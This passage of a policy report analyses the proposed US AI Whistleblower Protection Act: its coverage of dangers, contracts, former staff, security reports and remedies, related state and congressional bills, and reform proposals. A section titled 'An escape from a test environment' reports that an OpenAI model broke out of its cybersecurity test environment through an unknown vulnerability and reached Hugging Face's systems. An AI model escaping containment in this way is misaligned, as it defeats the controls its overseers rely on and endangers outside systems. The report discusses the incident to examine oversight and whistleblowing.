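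The same day, *Calls Grow for Law Protecting AI Whistleblowers* (Amintorabi, 2025) reported on Luskin's article and the Center's campaign. Amintorabi was an intern at the same firm, so these calls came largely from one group around Kohn. The group did know the problem first-hand. Kohn, Kohn & Colapinto's *The Urgent Case for the AI Whistleblower Protections* says the firm's anonymous clients had either broken their agreements with OpenAI or given up vested equity to speak freely.

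### Two designs for a law

That spring, the Institute for Law & AI, a research organisation, developed its own proposals, which Bullock and Arnold described in *How to design AI whistleblower legislation*. The table compares their design with Luskin's.

| Question | Luskin | Institute for Law & AI |
|---|---|---|
| What may someone report? | Violations, financial fraud, and threats to national security or public health and safety | Violations, and "substantial and specific" dangers to public health, public safety or national security |
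| Who may receive the report? | The company, Congress, and state or federal authorities | A designated government office or hotline, possibly as the only protected route for reports of danger |
| Whom does the law protect? | Current and former employees, job applicants and contractors | Employees, contractors, subcontractors and unpaid advisers |
| Can a contract remove the protection? | No, and it cannot force the whistleblower into arbitration | No |
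| What can a whistleblower win? | A jury trial, her job back, lost pay and other damages | Left open |

Luskin took most of her procedures from the Taxpayer First Act, a recent law that protects people who report tax offences. She reasoned that Congress had passed such laws unanimously or with little controversy, so an AI bill that copied them should be easier to pass. Her emphasis on court procedure reflects what a lawyer needs when representing a whistleblower who has been fired.

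The Institute focused more on getting useful information to the government. A designated office would have given Saunders his clear point of contact and Mitchell someone to call. The Institute suggested the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, which was then responsible for collecting safety information from AI developers, provided the Trump administration kept those reporting rules. Such an office could also handle trade secrets safely. Companies worry that an employee could hand valuable research to a competitor and call it whistleblowing, and protecting only reports made to one secure office would largely prevent this. But an employee who distrusted that office, or who reported to the wrong one by mistake, could lose her protection.

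Bullock and Arnold preferred the "substantial and specific danger" standard partly because they thought the early version of SB 53 was too narrow. It protected only warnings about a risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 100 people or causing at least $1 billion in damage, and only if the harm came about in one of four listed ways. Cyberattacks were on the list, but in Bullock and Arnold's version of the engineer's case the attacks would cause tens of millions of dollars in damage, so she would have had to show that crippled infrastructure could also kill or injure people on a large scale. An employee who learned that a model gave excellent advice on bombing buildings with conventional explosives would probably have had no protection, however many people might die, because conventional explosives were not on the list.

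They pointed to Illinois as a better model. Its law protects any employee who believes in good faith that her employer's activity poses a substantial and specific danger to employees, public health or safety. Illinois, like New York, therefore protects some warnings about legal conduct.

The Institute also noticed a gap in state laws. California's statute and the early version of SB 53 prohibited any "rule, regulation, or policy" that prevented whistleblowing, but a contract that a company negotiates with one person might not count as a policy. The mutual nondisparagement agreements that OpenAI left in force in May 2024 could be such contracts. The Institute recommended the wording of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, under which employees cannot waive their rights through "any agreement, policy form, or condition of employment". With that wording, an employee would know before she spoke that her NDA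 could not remove her protection.

### Who wrote the bill?

No public record shows who drafted the AI Whistleblower Protection Act or when the work began. Senate staff usually develop a bill with the chamber's legislative lawyers, and those exchanges are confidential. Outside groups often suggest wording too, but they rarely disclose it.

In an interview quoted in his office's *ICYMI*, Sen. Chuck Grassley said AI whistleblowers had come to him to say "that things aren't right", and he criticised nondisclosure agreements that stop people from talking. This is consistent with what happened in July 2024, when whistleblowers gave his office the SEC letter. He did not say that they or anyone else had helped write the bill. In *Senators Coons, Grassley introduce AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025), Sen. Chris Coons' office also blames restrictive severance agreements and NDAs for discouraging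 disclosures to the government.

Similar wording doesn't prove that Kohn's circle or the Institute influenced the bill, because both borrowed from older whistleblower statutes that Grassley's staff knew well. Kohn's circle is an obvious candidate to have helped draft the bill, since he had represented the OpenAI whistleblowers and had a detailed plan for a law, but Luskin's list appeared less than a week before the bill, when the text was probably almost finished. The Institute's proposals also came out that spring. Bullock and Arnold later wrote that the bill met almost all of them, but they didn't claim any part in writing it.

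A third group, the Center for AI Policy, lobbied Congress for AI safety laws. Its *Bill Endorsements* includes Grassley's bill and an offer of discreet comments and edits on congressional offices' drafts. It does not indicate whether Grassley's office accepted.

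## The AI Whistleblower Protection Act set against the complaints of 2024

Grassley introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act on 15 May 2025, two days short of a year after Vox published its first article on OpenAI's exit agreement. His original cosponsors were the Democrats Coons, Amy Klobuchar and Brian Schatz and the Republicans Marsha Blackburn and Josh Hawley. The Senate referred the bill, S. 1792, to the HELP Committee. Two Californians, the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Ted Lieu, sponsored the House companion, H.R. 3460 (U.S. House of Representatives, *AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, 2025). It went to the Education and Workforce Committee, according to Fisher Phillips, a law firm that advises employers.

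### The sponsors' reasons

In the press release *Grassley Introduces AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, Senator Chuck Grassley's office presented the bill as a response to AI companies' "restrictive severance and nondisclosure agreements," which it said discouraged current and former employees from making disclosures to the federal government, including Congress. The only earlier event the release gave as background was Grassley's 2024 letter to Altman.

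The release described the agreements as a current problem but named no company that still used such terms. OpenAI had dropped the nondisparagement clause from its standard papers a year before. A few weeks later, the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act* changed the sentence to refer to the companies' "alleged use" of the agreements. The more cautious wording was fair, since no court or agency had publicly ruled on OpenAI's contracts.

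The other sponsors quoted in the first release raised different concerns. Coons worried that technology companies know far more about their products' risks than regulators, independent researchers and the public do. Obernolte called the protection of people who report security vulnerabilities "a matter of national security". Schatz, who had asked OpenAI in July 2024 whether it could stop critics from selling their equity, mentioned reports of "significant dangers, security failures, or breaches of the law", which match the three subjects the bill covers.

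### Four complaints and the bill's answers

The U.S. Senate's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025) would bar employers from firing, demoting, threatening, blacklisting or otherwise discriminating against someone for reporting an "AI violation" or an "AI security vulnerability". Whistleblowers could report to a regulator, a law enforcement agency, the Attorney General, or any member or committee of Congress. They could also report inside the company, to their supervisor or to someone they reasonably believe has the authority to deal with the problem. They would be protected even if they were mistaken, as long as their belief was reasonable.

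| Complaint in 2024 | The bill's answer | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| The law protected only reports of illegal acts | Protects reports that a company failed to respond appropriately to a substantial and specific danger | Speculative harms; broken safety promises |
| Contracts silenced people | No contract can waive the bill's rights or force a whistleblower into arbitration first | Companies may keep the clauses and use them against public critics |
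| Former staff were exposed | Covers former employees and contractors, and retaliation after they leave | Outside testers whom the AI company does not pay |
| Security was weak | Protects reports of lapses that could let someone steal a leading AI system | Older systems |

The first row matters most to the engineer in San Francisco. Her test results could support a reasonable belief that the model posed a substantial and specific danger, and the bill allows reports to a federal agency. The bill uses the same phrase as the law protecting federal employees, so courts would probably judge the danger as they do under that law, by its likelihood, timing and severity. The bill also covers dangers to national security, which the federal employees' law does not mention. Her colleague who feared that AI might one day escape human control would still have a weak claim. Bullock and Arnold expect reports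 of "highly speculative future harms" would probably go unprotected.

One argument for protecting employees who report legal conduct is based on Napster, the file-sharing service founded in 1999. At first it was unclear whether Napster was legal, and by the time courts had decided, new sites were using slightly different technology. The Supreme Court did not settle the matter until 2005. AI employees could likewise see a danger years before anyone knew whether it was illegal.

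But the engineer would have to report more than a danger, because the bill defines the violation as a "failure to appropriately respond" to one. In their paper *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues (2026) call this condition unprecedented in federal whistleblower law. The bill does not define an appropriate response. In Bullock and Arnold's version of her case, the company adds safeguards that its own staff consider easy to get around, and it would present those safeguards in court as its response.

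Gitau and colleagues argue that a whistleblower would have to show both that there was a danger and that the response was inadequate. This may overstate her burden, since she needs only to reasonably believe that a violation occurred. Timing could cause her more trouble. Suppose she finishes the test on Monday, tells her supervisor that afternoon and loses her job on Tuesday. When she made her report, the company had not yet failed to respond, so a court that read the words literally might decide that she had reported a danger but not a violation. Judges might well avoid that result, because it would give the least protection to those who report soonest, but her employer could still use the wording to argue for it.

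The danger provision also fits the hurried tests of GPT-4o poorly. Breaking a voluntary safety plan is not in itself a violation under the bill, so a tester would have to identify a particular danger that the company had failed to address or a federal law that it had broken. Luskin, in *What the AI Whistleblower Protection Act Would Mean for Tech Workers*, recommends extending the bill to cases where a company ignores its own safety procedures, and gives the GPT-4o tests as an example. Her change would not have protected the employees who described the tests to the Washington Post, because the bill covers reports to officials and managers but not to newspapers.

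### People who have left, and people who never joined

OpenAI pressured people as they left, so a law that covered only current employees would not have protected them. The bill covers former employees and former independent contractors. It bans discrimination in the terms of both employment and "post-employment", but does not define the latter. Vested units and access to tender offers seem to fit, because they are financial ties that remain after someone leaves. A lawsuit against a former employee fits less obviously, although her lawyer could argue that the company was discriminating against her "in any other manner".

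The bill defines an employer as someone who pays the whistleblower for work, which leaves people outside the company's payroll in a weaker position. Gitau and colleagues point out that researchers at independent organisations often test unreleased models under a partnership with the developer, not a paid contract. Such a researcher might discover that the developer had published only the favourable results. If the developer then pressed her own employer to dismiss her, she would have difficulty bringing a claim against the developer.

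The bill does, though, cover more employees than SB 53, the California law of September 2025. OnLabor's *The Fight to Protect AI Whistleblowers* explains that the state law covers staff responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents, and that it is unclear which employees fit this description. A product engineer who came across a danger by accident could be covered by the federal bill but not by the state law.

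### Reports about weak security

The bill treats security separately from other dangers. A whistleblower may report any lapse that could let someone obtain a state-of-the-art AI system "by theft or other means", without having to show that the theft would endanger the public or that the company had responded badly. Whistleblowers would therefore win protection more easily for reporting a poorly guarded model than for reporting a dangerous one.

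William Saunders told the Senate about weak access controls at OpenAI. If he had reported them to a regulator earlier, while GPT-4 was among the leading models, his report would have qualified under the Act. A report of the same flaw might not qualify once competitors had overtaken GPT-4, even if a thief could still do harm with the older model.

Leopold Aschenbrenner's dismissal would be a good test of this provision. By his account, OpenAI told him that it would have warned him instead of firing him if he had not sent the board his memo about weak security. Under the bill, he would have to show that a protected report was a contributing factor in his dismissal, and that remark would be strong evidence. OpenAI could still win by proving that it would have fired him for the leak anyway. It could also argue that the memo was not a protected report, because the bill covers internal reports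 to supervisors and to people "working for the employer", and an outside director might be neither.

### Would the bill void a nondisparagement clause?

Under the bill's final sentence, no contract, policy or condition of employment could waive or alter the "rights and remedies provided for in this section". Interpretations of this provision differ. Fisher Phillips tells employers that the bill would override nondisclosure agreements, and AIWI describes it as making restrictive ones unenforceable. Senator Chuck Grassley said in an interview published by his office that the legislation "isn't about upending any non-disclosure agreements or ending companies' rights to confidentiality".

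The text supports Grassley's reading. The bill protects the right to report certain things to certain people without retaliation, and it voids a nondisparagement clause only where the clause would take that right away. If a former employee who signed OpenAI's old exit agreement tells a House committee that a model can plan cyberattacks on power grids, the company cannot use the clause against her. But the bill gives her no defence if she describes the same danger in a newspaper, or merely writes that the company's published safety policy is weak.

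The bill also would not stop a company from asking people to sign such a clause. It prohibits retaliation for something an employee has already done, and a company that gives every departing employee the same form is not reacting to anybody's report. The SEC's Rule 21F-17 is stricter. The agency used it to penalise the contractor KBR for its contract wording alone. Gitau and colleagues object that the bill helps people who know their rights and are willing to take a risk, while a larger group stays silent because they believe, rightly or wrongly, that their contract forbids them to speak. Before Grassley introduced the bill, the Institute for Law & AI had considered both banning such contracts and making them unenforceable, and thought the second would be less controversial.

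OpenAI's 2024 exit agreement already let signers give information to federal agencies, so the bill would have changed only a few things for them. They could have reported to Congress, which the agreement's exceptions left out. They could not have signed away a retaliation claim under the bill, and they could have taken that claim to the Labor Department and then to court without first going through private arbitration. They would still have promised never to criticise OpenAI in public, the term that caused the scandal.

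The strongest allegation in the SEC complaint was that OpenAI made employees give up whistleblower awards. The bill does not address this and, as Luskin notes, offers no awards of its own. Employees who reported securities violations would still rely on the SEC's rule to protect their awards.

### Complaints and remedies

A whistleblower who suffers retaliation would first complain to the Labor Department. If it reached no final decision within 180 days, she could take her case to a federal court and ask for a jury, unless she had caused the delay in bad faith. This would have spared John Barnett, the Boeing whistleblower, a wait of nearly four years for an investigation. If she won, she would get her job back with the same seniority, twice her lost pay with interest, and compensation that includes her legal costs. The bill appears to give her at least six years to sue, but she can go to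 court only after complaining to the department. Those complaints follow the procedure for aviation workers, who have 90 days to file, according to Wilson and colleagues. An employee who relied on the six-year limit could therefore lose her claim after 90 days.

### Kokotajlo's case under the bill

Daniel Kokotajlo risked more over the exit agreement than anyone else is publicly known to have risked, although he kept his equity. If the bill had been law at the time, it would have protected few of his statements, and perhaps none.

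In 2023 Kokotajlo told Altman that OpenAI should "pivot to safety". Altman had the authority to act, so he was a permitted recipient. But Kokotajlo was asking the company to change its priorities, like the Environmental Protection Agency employee in the Senate's old example. For the bill to protect him, he would have needed to name a system and the harm it could cause. His resignation message had the same problem, and he sent it to his team, most of whom probably had no power to fix anything. The bill would not have covered his online posts or his New York Times interview, whatever he said in them.

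His most specific allegation concerned Microsoft's tests of a new Bing in India. By his account in the NZ Herald, the safety board that Microsoft shared with OpenAI learned of the tests from reports that Bing was behaving strangely towards users, and then did nothing to stop a wider release. If he had taken this to a senator instead of a newspaper, he could have reported Microsoft under the bill, which does not require the wrongdoer to be the whistleblower's employer. He would still have struggled to show that strange replies from a search engine were a substantial danger, and skipping a voluntary safety review broke no obvious federal law. Microsoft later admitted that he was right about the tests, but the bill does not protect a report just because it is true.

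Under the bill's text, OpenAI could have cancelled his vested units without breaking the law, unless he could show that it was really punishing him for an earlier protected report. The bill probably covers this form of punishment, since it applies to post-employment terms and to both direct and indirect discrimination. But under OpenAI's contracts, he would have lost the units because he had not signed a release, and refusing to sign a document is not the same as giving information to an official or a manager.

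Under the bill, an employee who wanted only to tell the government about a specific danger could have signed the agreement, kept her units and still reported it. The bill would have helped Kokotajlo less. He wanted to be free to criticise OpenAI openly, and signing would have restricted that nearly as much as it would have without the bill.

Suppose he had reported a serious danger to Congress and OpenAI had retaliated by cancelling his units. He had resigned, so he had no lost salary to double. He could recover $3.4 million if a court treated the units, worth about $1.7 million, as back pay, but only $1.7 million if it treated them as ordinary damages. The bill does not mention equity. Gitau and colleagues think it would probably let a whistleblower recover vested equity, but they consider the law on unvested equity unsettled. They cite *Shah v. Skillz Inc.*, in which a California court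 held that stock options are not wages. That ruling also weakens Lawrence Lessig's June 2024 argument that California treats vested options as wages, although OpenAI's profit units were not stock options and a court might treat them differently.

A court could avoid some of this by ordering OpenAI to restore the units, because the bill allows "any other appropriate remedy". If the company had instead excluded him from a tender offer, the court could order it to let him sell in the next one, but the price might have fallen by then. He would have to prove how much he lost by missing the earlier sale.

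### No protected route to the public

The signatories of the right to warn letter had complained that whistleblower law focused on illegal acts, and the bill's danger provision addresses that complaint. The bill does less to meet the letter's four principles. It protects official reports from nondisparagement clauses but not public criticism, even when an employee has tried every other channel first.

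Some US whistleblower statutes limit who may receive a report, while others protect public disclosures, according to the House Office of the Whistleblower Ombuds. Under the Whistleblower Protection Act, whether a public disclosure is protected depends on the information. Teresa Chambers, the Park Police chief, won her case under the act after speaking to the Washington Post. Grassley's bill borrows the standard that protected her, but a safety manager at an AI company who gave a similar interview would have no claim. Gitau and colleagues call protection for going directly to the public unprecedented in the United States, but Chambers's case contradicts this, at least for government employees. They make a stronger point when they object that an AI employee would have to stay within official channels, even useless ones, or lose all her protection.

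The bill also does not create an anonymous channel like the one the signatories had wanted, or require companies to set one up. An employee who took her concern to an independent expert body would be protected only if that body was also a regulator or a law enforcement agency. She could still send an unsigned letter to a senator. If her employer guessed that she had written it and fired her, she could bring a claim, but she would have to prove that the company fired her because of the letter.

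The bill also does not name an office to receive warnings, which the Institute had recommended and witnesses at the 2024 hearing had wanted. An employee can report to nearly any regulator, so she is less likely to lose her protection by choosing the wrong one. But the agency she chooses may have no AI expertise, and the bill does not require it or anyone else to investigate her warning. The Labor Department would investigate only how her employer had treated her.

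Wilson and colleagues wanted companies to tell employees about their rights. The bill does not require this either. The omission is important if companies can keep using contracts that appear to forbid what the law allows, because an employee who had read only her contract might never find out that she could go to Congress.

### Trade secrets and the narrow scope

The main argument for protecting only disclosures to officials and managers is that a broader law could help people steal technology. If whistleblower law protected every disclosure about leading AI models, the Institute argues, a company could hire a competitor's employee and have her bring the model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Companies would then have less reason to pay for research. Transformer accepts that executives have grounds to fear staff releasing trade secrets "under the guise of whistleblowing".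 The public could also be harmed if the engineer gave her full test results to a newspaper, because they might show attackers how to get around the model's safeguards.

Wilson and colleagues think companies exaggerate the danger that whistleblowers pose to trade secrets. A whistleblower can often describe a risk without revealing how a system works, and if she needs a trade secret as evidence, she can share it with the authorities alone. They found few examples of whistleblowers who had harmed a company by exposing its secrets, and in those cases the secret was part of the wrongdoing. They cite Theranos, where three whistleblowers revealed that the company's blood-testing technology did not work. This is a good argument for protecting confidential reports to the government, which the bill already does, but it offers less support for protecting people who warn the public. Wilson and colleagues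 would themselves keep the ban on disclosing trade secrets publicly.

Saunders's distinction between trade secrets and facts that are merely private offers a better answer on public warnings. Knowing that the safety team had one week to test GPT-4o would not help a competitor rebuild the model. Congress could therefore protect some public warnings without protecting the disclosure of trade secrets, although employees and courts would have to decide which facts were trade secrets. The trade secret argument is weaker still as a defence of nondisparagement clauses, since OpenAI's clause covered criticism based entirely on public facts.

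Even a confidential report could raise a trade secret problem under the bill. The bill protects only a "lawful act", and it does not change the Defend Trade Secrets Act, whose whistleblower exception covers only suspected violations of law. The engineer suspects a danger rather than a crime. If she gave an agency details of how her company trained the model, the company could sue her under trade secret law and argue that her report was not lawful. Her lawyer could reply that the bill defines a failure to respond to such a danger as an "AI violation". But the bill does not require companies to respond, so it is doubtful that failing to respond would violate the law. Wilson and colleagues would extend the trade secret exception to reports of significant risks to public welfare. Without that change, the engineer would be safer giving the agency her test results and leaving out the training methods.

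## The bills in Congress, June 2025 to December 2026

A year after Grassley introduced S. 1792, the HELP Committee had not acted on it. As of 21 May 2026, the U.S. Senate record listed only the bill's introduction and its referral to the committee, both on 15 May 2025. A committee hearing would have been the usual place to settle doubts about the bill's wording, such as what counts as an appropriate response to a danger.

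The bill went to HELP because it is mainly employment law. The official title of *S. 1792* (U.S. Senate, 2025) begins "To prohibit employment discrimination against whistleblowers", and the Labor Department would handle complaints. Grassley chaired the Judiciary Committee and could have scheduled a hearing and a vote himself if the Senate had sent the bill there. At HELP, he needed the cooperation of the chair, Bill Cassidy, a Republican from Louisiana.

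Elissa Slotkin, a Democrat from Michigan, was the only senator to cosponsor the bill after its introduction. She joined on 8 October 2025, according to the bill tracker PolicyRisk, bringing the total to four Democrats and two Republicans. By June 2026 only one of HELP's 23 members, a Republican, had cosponsored it, according to Legisletter's *S. 1792*, a page that helps constituents lobby for the bill. The committee's ten Democrats may well have had no objection to the bill, but none had cosponsored it, so Cassidy was under little pressure from his own committee to give it time.

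### Letters of support

Twenty-two groups, including the National Whistleblower Center, wrote to Cassidy in support of the bill. Senator Chuck Grassley's office welcomed the letter the same week and quoted its argument that employees and industry insiders, "rather than regulators", had consistently been among the first to warn about the technologies they were building. Before the bill, most of the public campaigning had come from Stephen Kohn and his associates. The campaign had now spread to labour, technology and consumer groups, with new signatories including the Center for Democracy & Technology, the National Employment Law Project, Encode AI and the National Decency Coalition.

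The 22 groups' letter is probably the coalition letter that Gitau and colleagues date to 10 June 2025. Grassley's office did not give the day, but it described his 2024 letter to Altman as sent "last year", which puts the groups' letter in 2025. Gitau and colleagues list only one other coalition letter, from 2 December 2025. Its signatories supported the bill but also opposed federal preemption, in which a federal law overrides state laws on the same subject.

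By then the groups had a state law to defend, because Newsom had signed SB 53 in September. They also had a practical reason to hold both positions. If Congress cancelled the states' AI rules, employees would have fewer violations to report under state whistleblower law, even if Congress also passed Grassley's bill.

Grassley's office still cited the events of 2024 in arguing for the bill, noting that more than a dozen AI employees had said publicly that June that confidentiality agreements and fear of retaliation stopped them from raising concerns. It gave Grassley's letter to Altman as the only background.

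### The defence bill amendment

On 24 June 2026, with about six months of the Congress left, Grassley and Coons tried to bypass the HELP Committee by filing their proposal as SA 6115, an amendment to S. 4784, the Senate's defence bill for fiscal 2027. The Congressional Record (2026) lists 541 amendments that senators filed that day, and Grassley was the lead sponsor of at least four others.

The Senate ordered SA 6115 "to lie on the table", which for a newly filed amendment means that a senator can call it up later, not that it was rejected. Senators never call up most of the amendments they file to the defence bill. To become law, SA 6115 would first have to get into the Senate's version of the bill, either through its own vote or in a package of amendments that nobody opposes. Negotiators would then have to keep it when they reconciled the Senate's version with the House's.

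The proposal fits reasonably in a defence bill because it would protect reports about dangers to national security and weak protection of leading AI systems. The disadvantage is that HELP would never examine the wording. If the amendment keeps the condition that a company must have failed to "appropriately respond" to a danger, judges would have to interpret it without a committee report.

Sayidali and colleagues describe the amendment as nearly identical to S. 1792, but also write that it strengthens the original by protecting contractors as well as employees and by providing "meaningful remedies". S. 1792 already covers independent contractors and offers reinstatement and double back pay, so these improvements look small unless the amendment also covers people who work for a contractor. That would matter to a tester at an outside firm that OpenAI pays to examine a model. Under S. 1792,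 her firm is the contractor and she is only its employee, so she might have no claim if OpenAI pressed the firm to dismiss her.

On 3 December, Congress was still considering whether to include stricter controls on chip exports in the defence bill, according to the Washington Sun's *Lawmakers Look for Trump's Approval to Move on Stricter AI Chip Export Controls* (2026). It is unclear whether the final text will include the whistleblower amendment.

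### Whistleblowers in the larger House bills

Jay Obernolte, the lead sponsor of the bill's House companion, also included whistleblower protection in a much broader proposal, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026). He drafted it with Lori Trahan, who had joined Elizabeth Warren in questioning Altman in August 2024. The draft, dated 2 June, has a subtitle on transparency, independent verification and whistleblower protections. Section 113 is headed "Anti-retaliation protection for AI whistleblowers".

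Helen Toner had told the Senate in 2024 that whistleblowers needed help partly because so few rules applied to AI companies. A bill that combines transparency rules with whistleblower protection could address both the lack of rules and the lack of protection. For example, if federal law required companies to describe their safety tests truthfully, an employee who knew that a description was false would have a violation to report. Grassley's bill would also protect that report, because it covers AI-related violations of federal law, so a transparency law would make his bill more useful even if Congress passed the two separately.

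Sayidali and colleagues say the Great American AI Act follows good practice "to an extent". They credit the current proposals as a group with protecting people who reasonably believe what they report, covering reports both inside and outside the company, and barring contracts that force disputes into arbitration. They rate Grassley's bill as the strongest, and call its protection for warnings about dangers that break no law its "defining feature". This suggests that the House draft is weaker at protecting such warnings, including one from the engineer whose model could plan cyberattacks.

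A broad bill also risks losing the votes of members who do not object to protecting whistleblowers but oppose its other provisions. In California, Newsom's objections to the rest of SB 1047 similarly blocked its whistleblower clauses.

By late summer the House was discussing another large AI bill, the FRONTIER Act. Representative Suhas Subramanyam, a Democrat, wanted a committee to debate, amend and vote on it in September. Kelley (2026), in *Lawmaker pushes for AI containment language in FRONTIER Act*, reports that Subramanyam also wanted to add language on containing AI systems. It is unclear whether the FRONTIER Act keeps the whistleblower section of the June draft.

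The whistleblower bill also had to compete with Congress's other AI bills. Bullis (2026), in *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch*, counted dozens of House and Senate bills to regulate the industry or help it grow.

Meanwhile, in early June, Trump signed an executive order asking developers to submit their most advanced models for federal review up to 30 days before releasing them to "trusted partners", according to Tech Policy Press' *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (2026). The order also told agencies, including the National Security Agency, to develop a classified process for assessing such models. Because submission is voluntary, an employee whose company skipped the review would still have no violation to report.

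The order may at least give the government some officials who can understand a technical warning, which the witnesses at the 2024 hearing had wanted. But the National Security Agency is an intelligence agency, not a regulator, so Grassley's bill might not protect an engineer who took her test results directly to the agency's experts, though it would protect her if she sent them to a senator.

### A dismissal at OpenAI

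In January 2026 OpenAI fired a senior safety executive, which gave supporters of the bill another example besides the exit agreements of 2024. Sayidali and colleagues write that she was fired within weeks of objecting to the launch of an "adult mode" and raising concerns about child safety. OpenAI said her departure was unrelated to the issues she had raised and attributed it to "sexual discrimination against a male employee", which she denies.

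Outsiders can't tell from these accounts why OpenAI fired her. Sayidali and colleagues treat the uncertainty itself as a problem, because almost nobody can prove that such a dismissal was retaliation, and employees still at the company will notice that.

Grassley's bill would have let her challenge OpenAI's explanation in court, but only if her objections counted as protected disclosures. A warning that children could get past a particular age check might qualify if she reasonably believed that the danger was serious and that OpenAI had not dealt with it properly. A general objection that the launch was unwise probably would not. If one of her warnings qualified, the short time between it and her dismissal would help her case, but OpenAI could try to prove that it would have fired her anyway over the alleged discrimination.

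Her case also differs from the 2024 controversy in that nobody has alleged that a contract silenced her. She raised her concerns while she still worked at OpenAI, and the dispute is about what the company did next. The bill addresses that situation more directly than that of a departing employee who must choose between her equity and her freedom to criticise the company.

### An escape from a test environment

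In July 2026, an OpenAI model broke out of the environment where the company was testing the model's cybersecurity abilities. It exploited a previously unknown vulnerability and reached the systems of Hugging Face, where Margaret Mitchell worked when she testified to the Senate in 2024.

Sayidali and colleagues ask what would have happened if an employee had seen the risk beforehand and reported it to a government body. Under existing law, her protection would have been uncertain for the same reasons as the engineer's. Under Grassley's bill, it would depend on how precise her warning was. For example, she could help show that the harm was likely and imminent by reporting that a certain model was good at finding unknown vulnerabilities, that its test environment was connected to the internet, and that the next test would begin on Monday. She would also have to argue that the harm would be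 serious and that her managers had failed to deal with the problem.

The incident also helps the engineer's colleague who feared that AI systems might escape human control. Before July, a company could have dismissed almost any such warning as speculation, but now she can point to a model that escaped its test environment. She would still need evidence about a particular system, because one escape does not make every prediction of catastrophe specific.

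The bill's separate provision on weak security would probably not help her, because nobody obtained the OpenAI model when it reached Hugging Face. The provision would fit her situation better if the same weakness could also have let an intruder copy the model.

Members of Congress responded to the escape mainly by proposing controls on AI systems. *House AI 'Kill Switch' bill unveiled after OpenAI hack* (Baeza Garcia, 2026) reported on 23 July that House members had introduced a "kill switch" bill, which would let the government shut down or restrict risky models. A month later, Subramanyam pushed for containment language in the FRONTIER Act. Whistleblower protection would complement such rules, because officials need to know which model to shut down, and employees may be the first to find out.

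### California's SB 53

California's SB 53, already law, protects warnings about a catastrophic risk, which Sayidali and colleagues summarise as more than 50 deaths or injuries or $1 billion in damage. The casualty threshold is half that of an early version, but Grassley's bill sets no minimum.

The difference could decide the engineer's case. She tests models in San Francisco, so SB 53 probably covers her. But the damage in Bullock and Arnold's version of her case is far below $1 billion, so she would have to show a risk to people, for instance from power cuts at hospitals. Under the federal bill she could rely on a smaller danger, but she would also have to deal with the condition about her company's response. The bill hasn't passed, so it doesn't protect her yet.

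Even if Congress passed the bill, it would not protect some reports about breaches of SB 53, because the only legal violations it covers are violations of federal law. A researcher who told a federal agency that her company was breaking California's safety framework requirements would also need to identify a federal violation or a substantial danger, or else rely on state law. For this reason, Gitau and colleagues recommend adding violations of state AI laws to the bill, along with state regulators and attorneys general as permitted recipients of reports.

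### Proposals to strengthen the bill

AIWI published those recommendations in July 2026 with the Center for AI Risk Management & Alignment (CARMA), a think tank. The two groups want Congress to pass the bill, ideally with changes. They would delete the words "failure to appropriately respond", so that the engineer would only have to reasonably believe there was a danger. Several of their other changes concern the pressures that OpenAI's contracts had revealed.

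**Contracts.** Gitau and colleagues propose copying Rule 21F-17 and making it illegal to impose or maintain an agreement that "could reasonably be understood" to restrict protected reports. OpenAI's 2024 exit agreement would probably have failed this test, because it had exceptions for agencies but not for Congress. If OpenAI had added that exception, it could have kept its lifelong ban on public criticism, because the rule would cover only reports that the bill protects.

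A second proposal would change that. Gitau and colleagues would protect a public disclosure in any of three situations:

- The employee has already reported the problem, and nobody has taken adequate action within a reasonable time.
- She reasonably believes there is an imminent and serious danger to public safety or health.
- She reasonably believes that official channels would be futile, or would lead to retaliation or the concealment of evidence.

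Together, the two proposals would make it illegal for a company to use a nondisparagement clause that appeared to forbid such disclosures. This would give employees much of what the right to warn signatories had asked for. Companies would probably object most to the third situation. Many employees who had read about OpenAI's exit agreements could reasonably fear retaliation, which would allow them to go to a newspaper without trying anyone else first. Gitau and colleagues exclude classified information but do not say what should happen to trade secrets. Congress could limit companies' objections by protecting disclosures only in the first two situations, at least at first.

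Gitau and colleagues propose that the bill's double back pay explicitly include equity. They cite self-reported figures showing median pay for Anthropic engineers of about $557,000 a year, 44 to 57 percent of it in equity. For an engineer out of work for a year at that pay, double back pay would be roughly $480,000 to $620,000 without equity and about $1.1 million with it, before interest. The larger sum would still be small for a leading AI company, but the engineer would no longer have to rely on a court to count equity as back pay.

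If a company punished someone within 90 days of a protected report, a court would presume retaliation unless the company showed otherwise. California already has such a rule. OpenAI dismissed the executive within weeks of her objections, so it would have had to disprove retaliation if those objections counted as protected. A court could also order a company to keep a whistleblower in her job while her case continued. Without such an order, an employee who wins years later may find that her team no longer exists.

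The same delay can be worse for foreign employees, many of whom hold visas that depend on their employer. An engineer on an H-1B visa who loses her job may have to leave the country before the Labor Department finishes its investigation. Gitau and colleagues propose treating the withdrawal of her visa petition as retaliation. If she could make a credible case, they would also let her stay and work for up to two years, renewable while her complaint was pending.

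The bill leaves out unpaid testing partners. Gitau and colleagues would protect them by covering anyone who has access to a non-public AI system under a written agreement. Grassley has seen an earlier law fail in a similar way. In 2010 he and Senator Patrick Leahy complained that the Labor Department had dismissed more than 1,000 of the first 1,600 whistleblower cases under the Sarbanes-Oxley Act. The department dismissed many of them on the grounds that the employee worked for a private subsidiary, not the listed company. Congress amended the law that year to cover subsidiaries. An AI bill could avoid a similar gap by covering outside testers from the start.

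The two groups would also protect people who help a whistleblower and people who refuse an order they reasonably believe would break the law. The second change would help an employee who refused her manager's order to send a regulator a false test report. It would not have helped Daniel Kokotajlo when he refused to sign the exit agreement, because signing it would not have broken any law.

Finally, Gitau and colleagues propose penalties on top of what a whistleblower could win. A company could pay up to 1 percent of its worldwide annual revenue for each violation, so a company with $5 billion in revenue could pay up to $50 million. Managers who deliberately retaliated could go to prison for up to a year, or up to five years if the whistleblower had disclosed a substantial and specific danger.

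Most of the proposals have precedents in other laws, but some would make the bill harder to pass. Adding immigration rights and prison sentences would invite the sort of opposition that Sophie Luskin had hoped to avoid by copying uncontroversial statutes. The ban on restrictive contracts and the explicit mention of equity look like better additions, because they address problems that employees faced in 2024 and need only a few sentences.

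### The end of the 119th Congress

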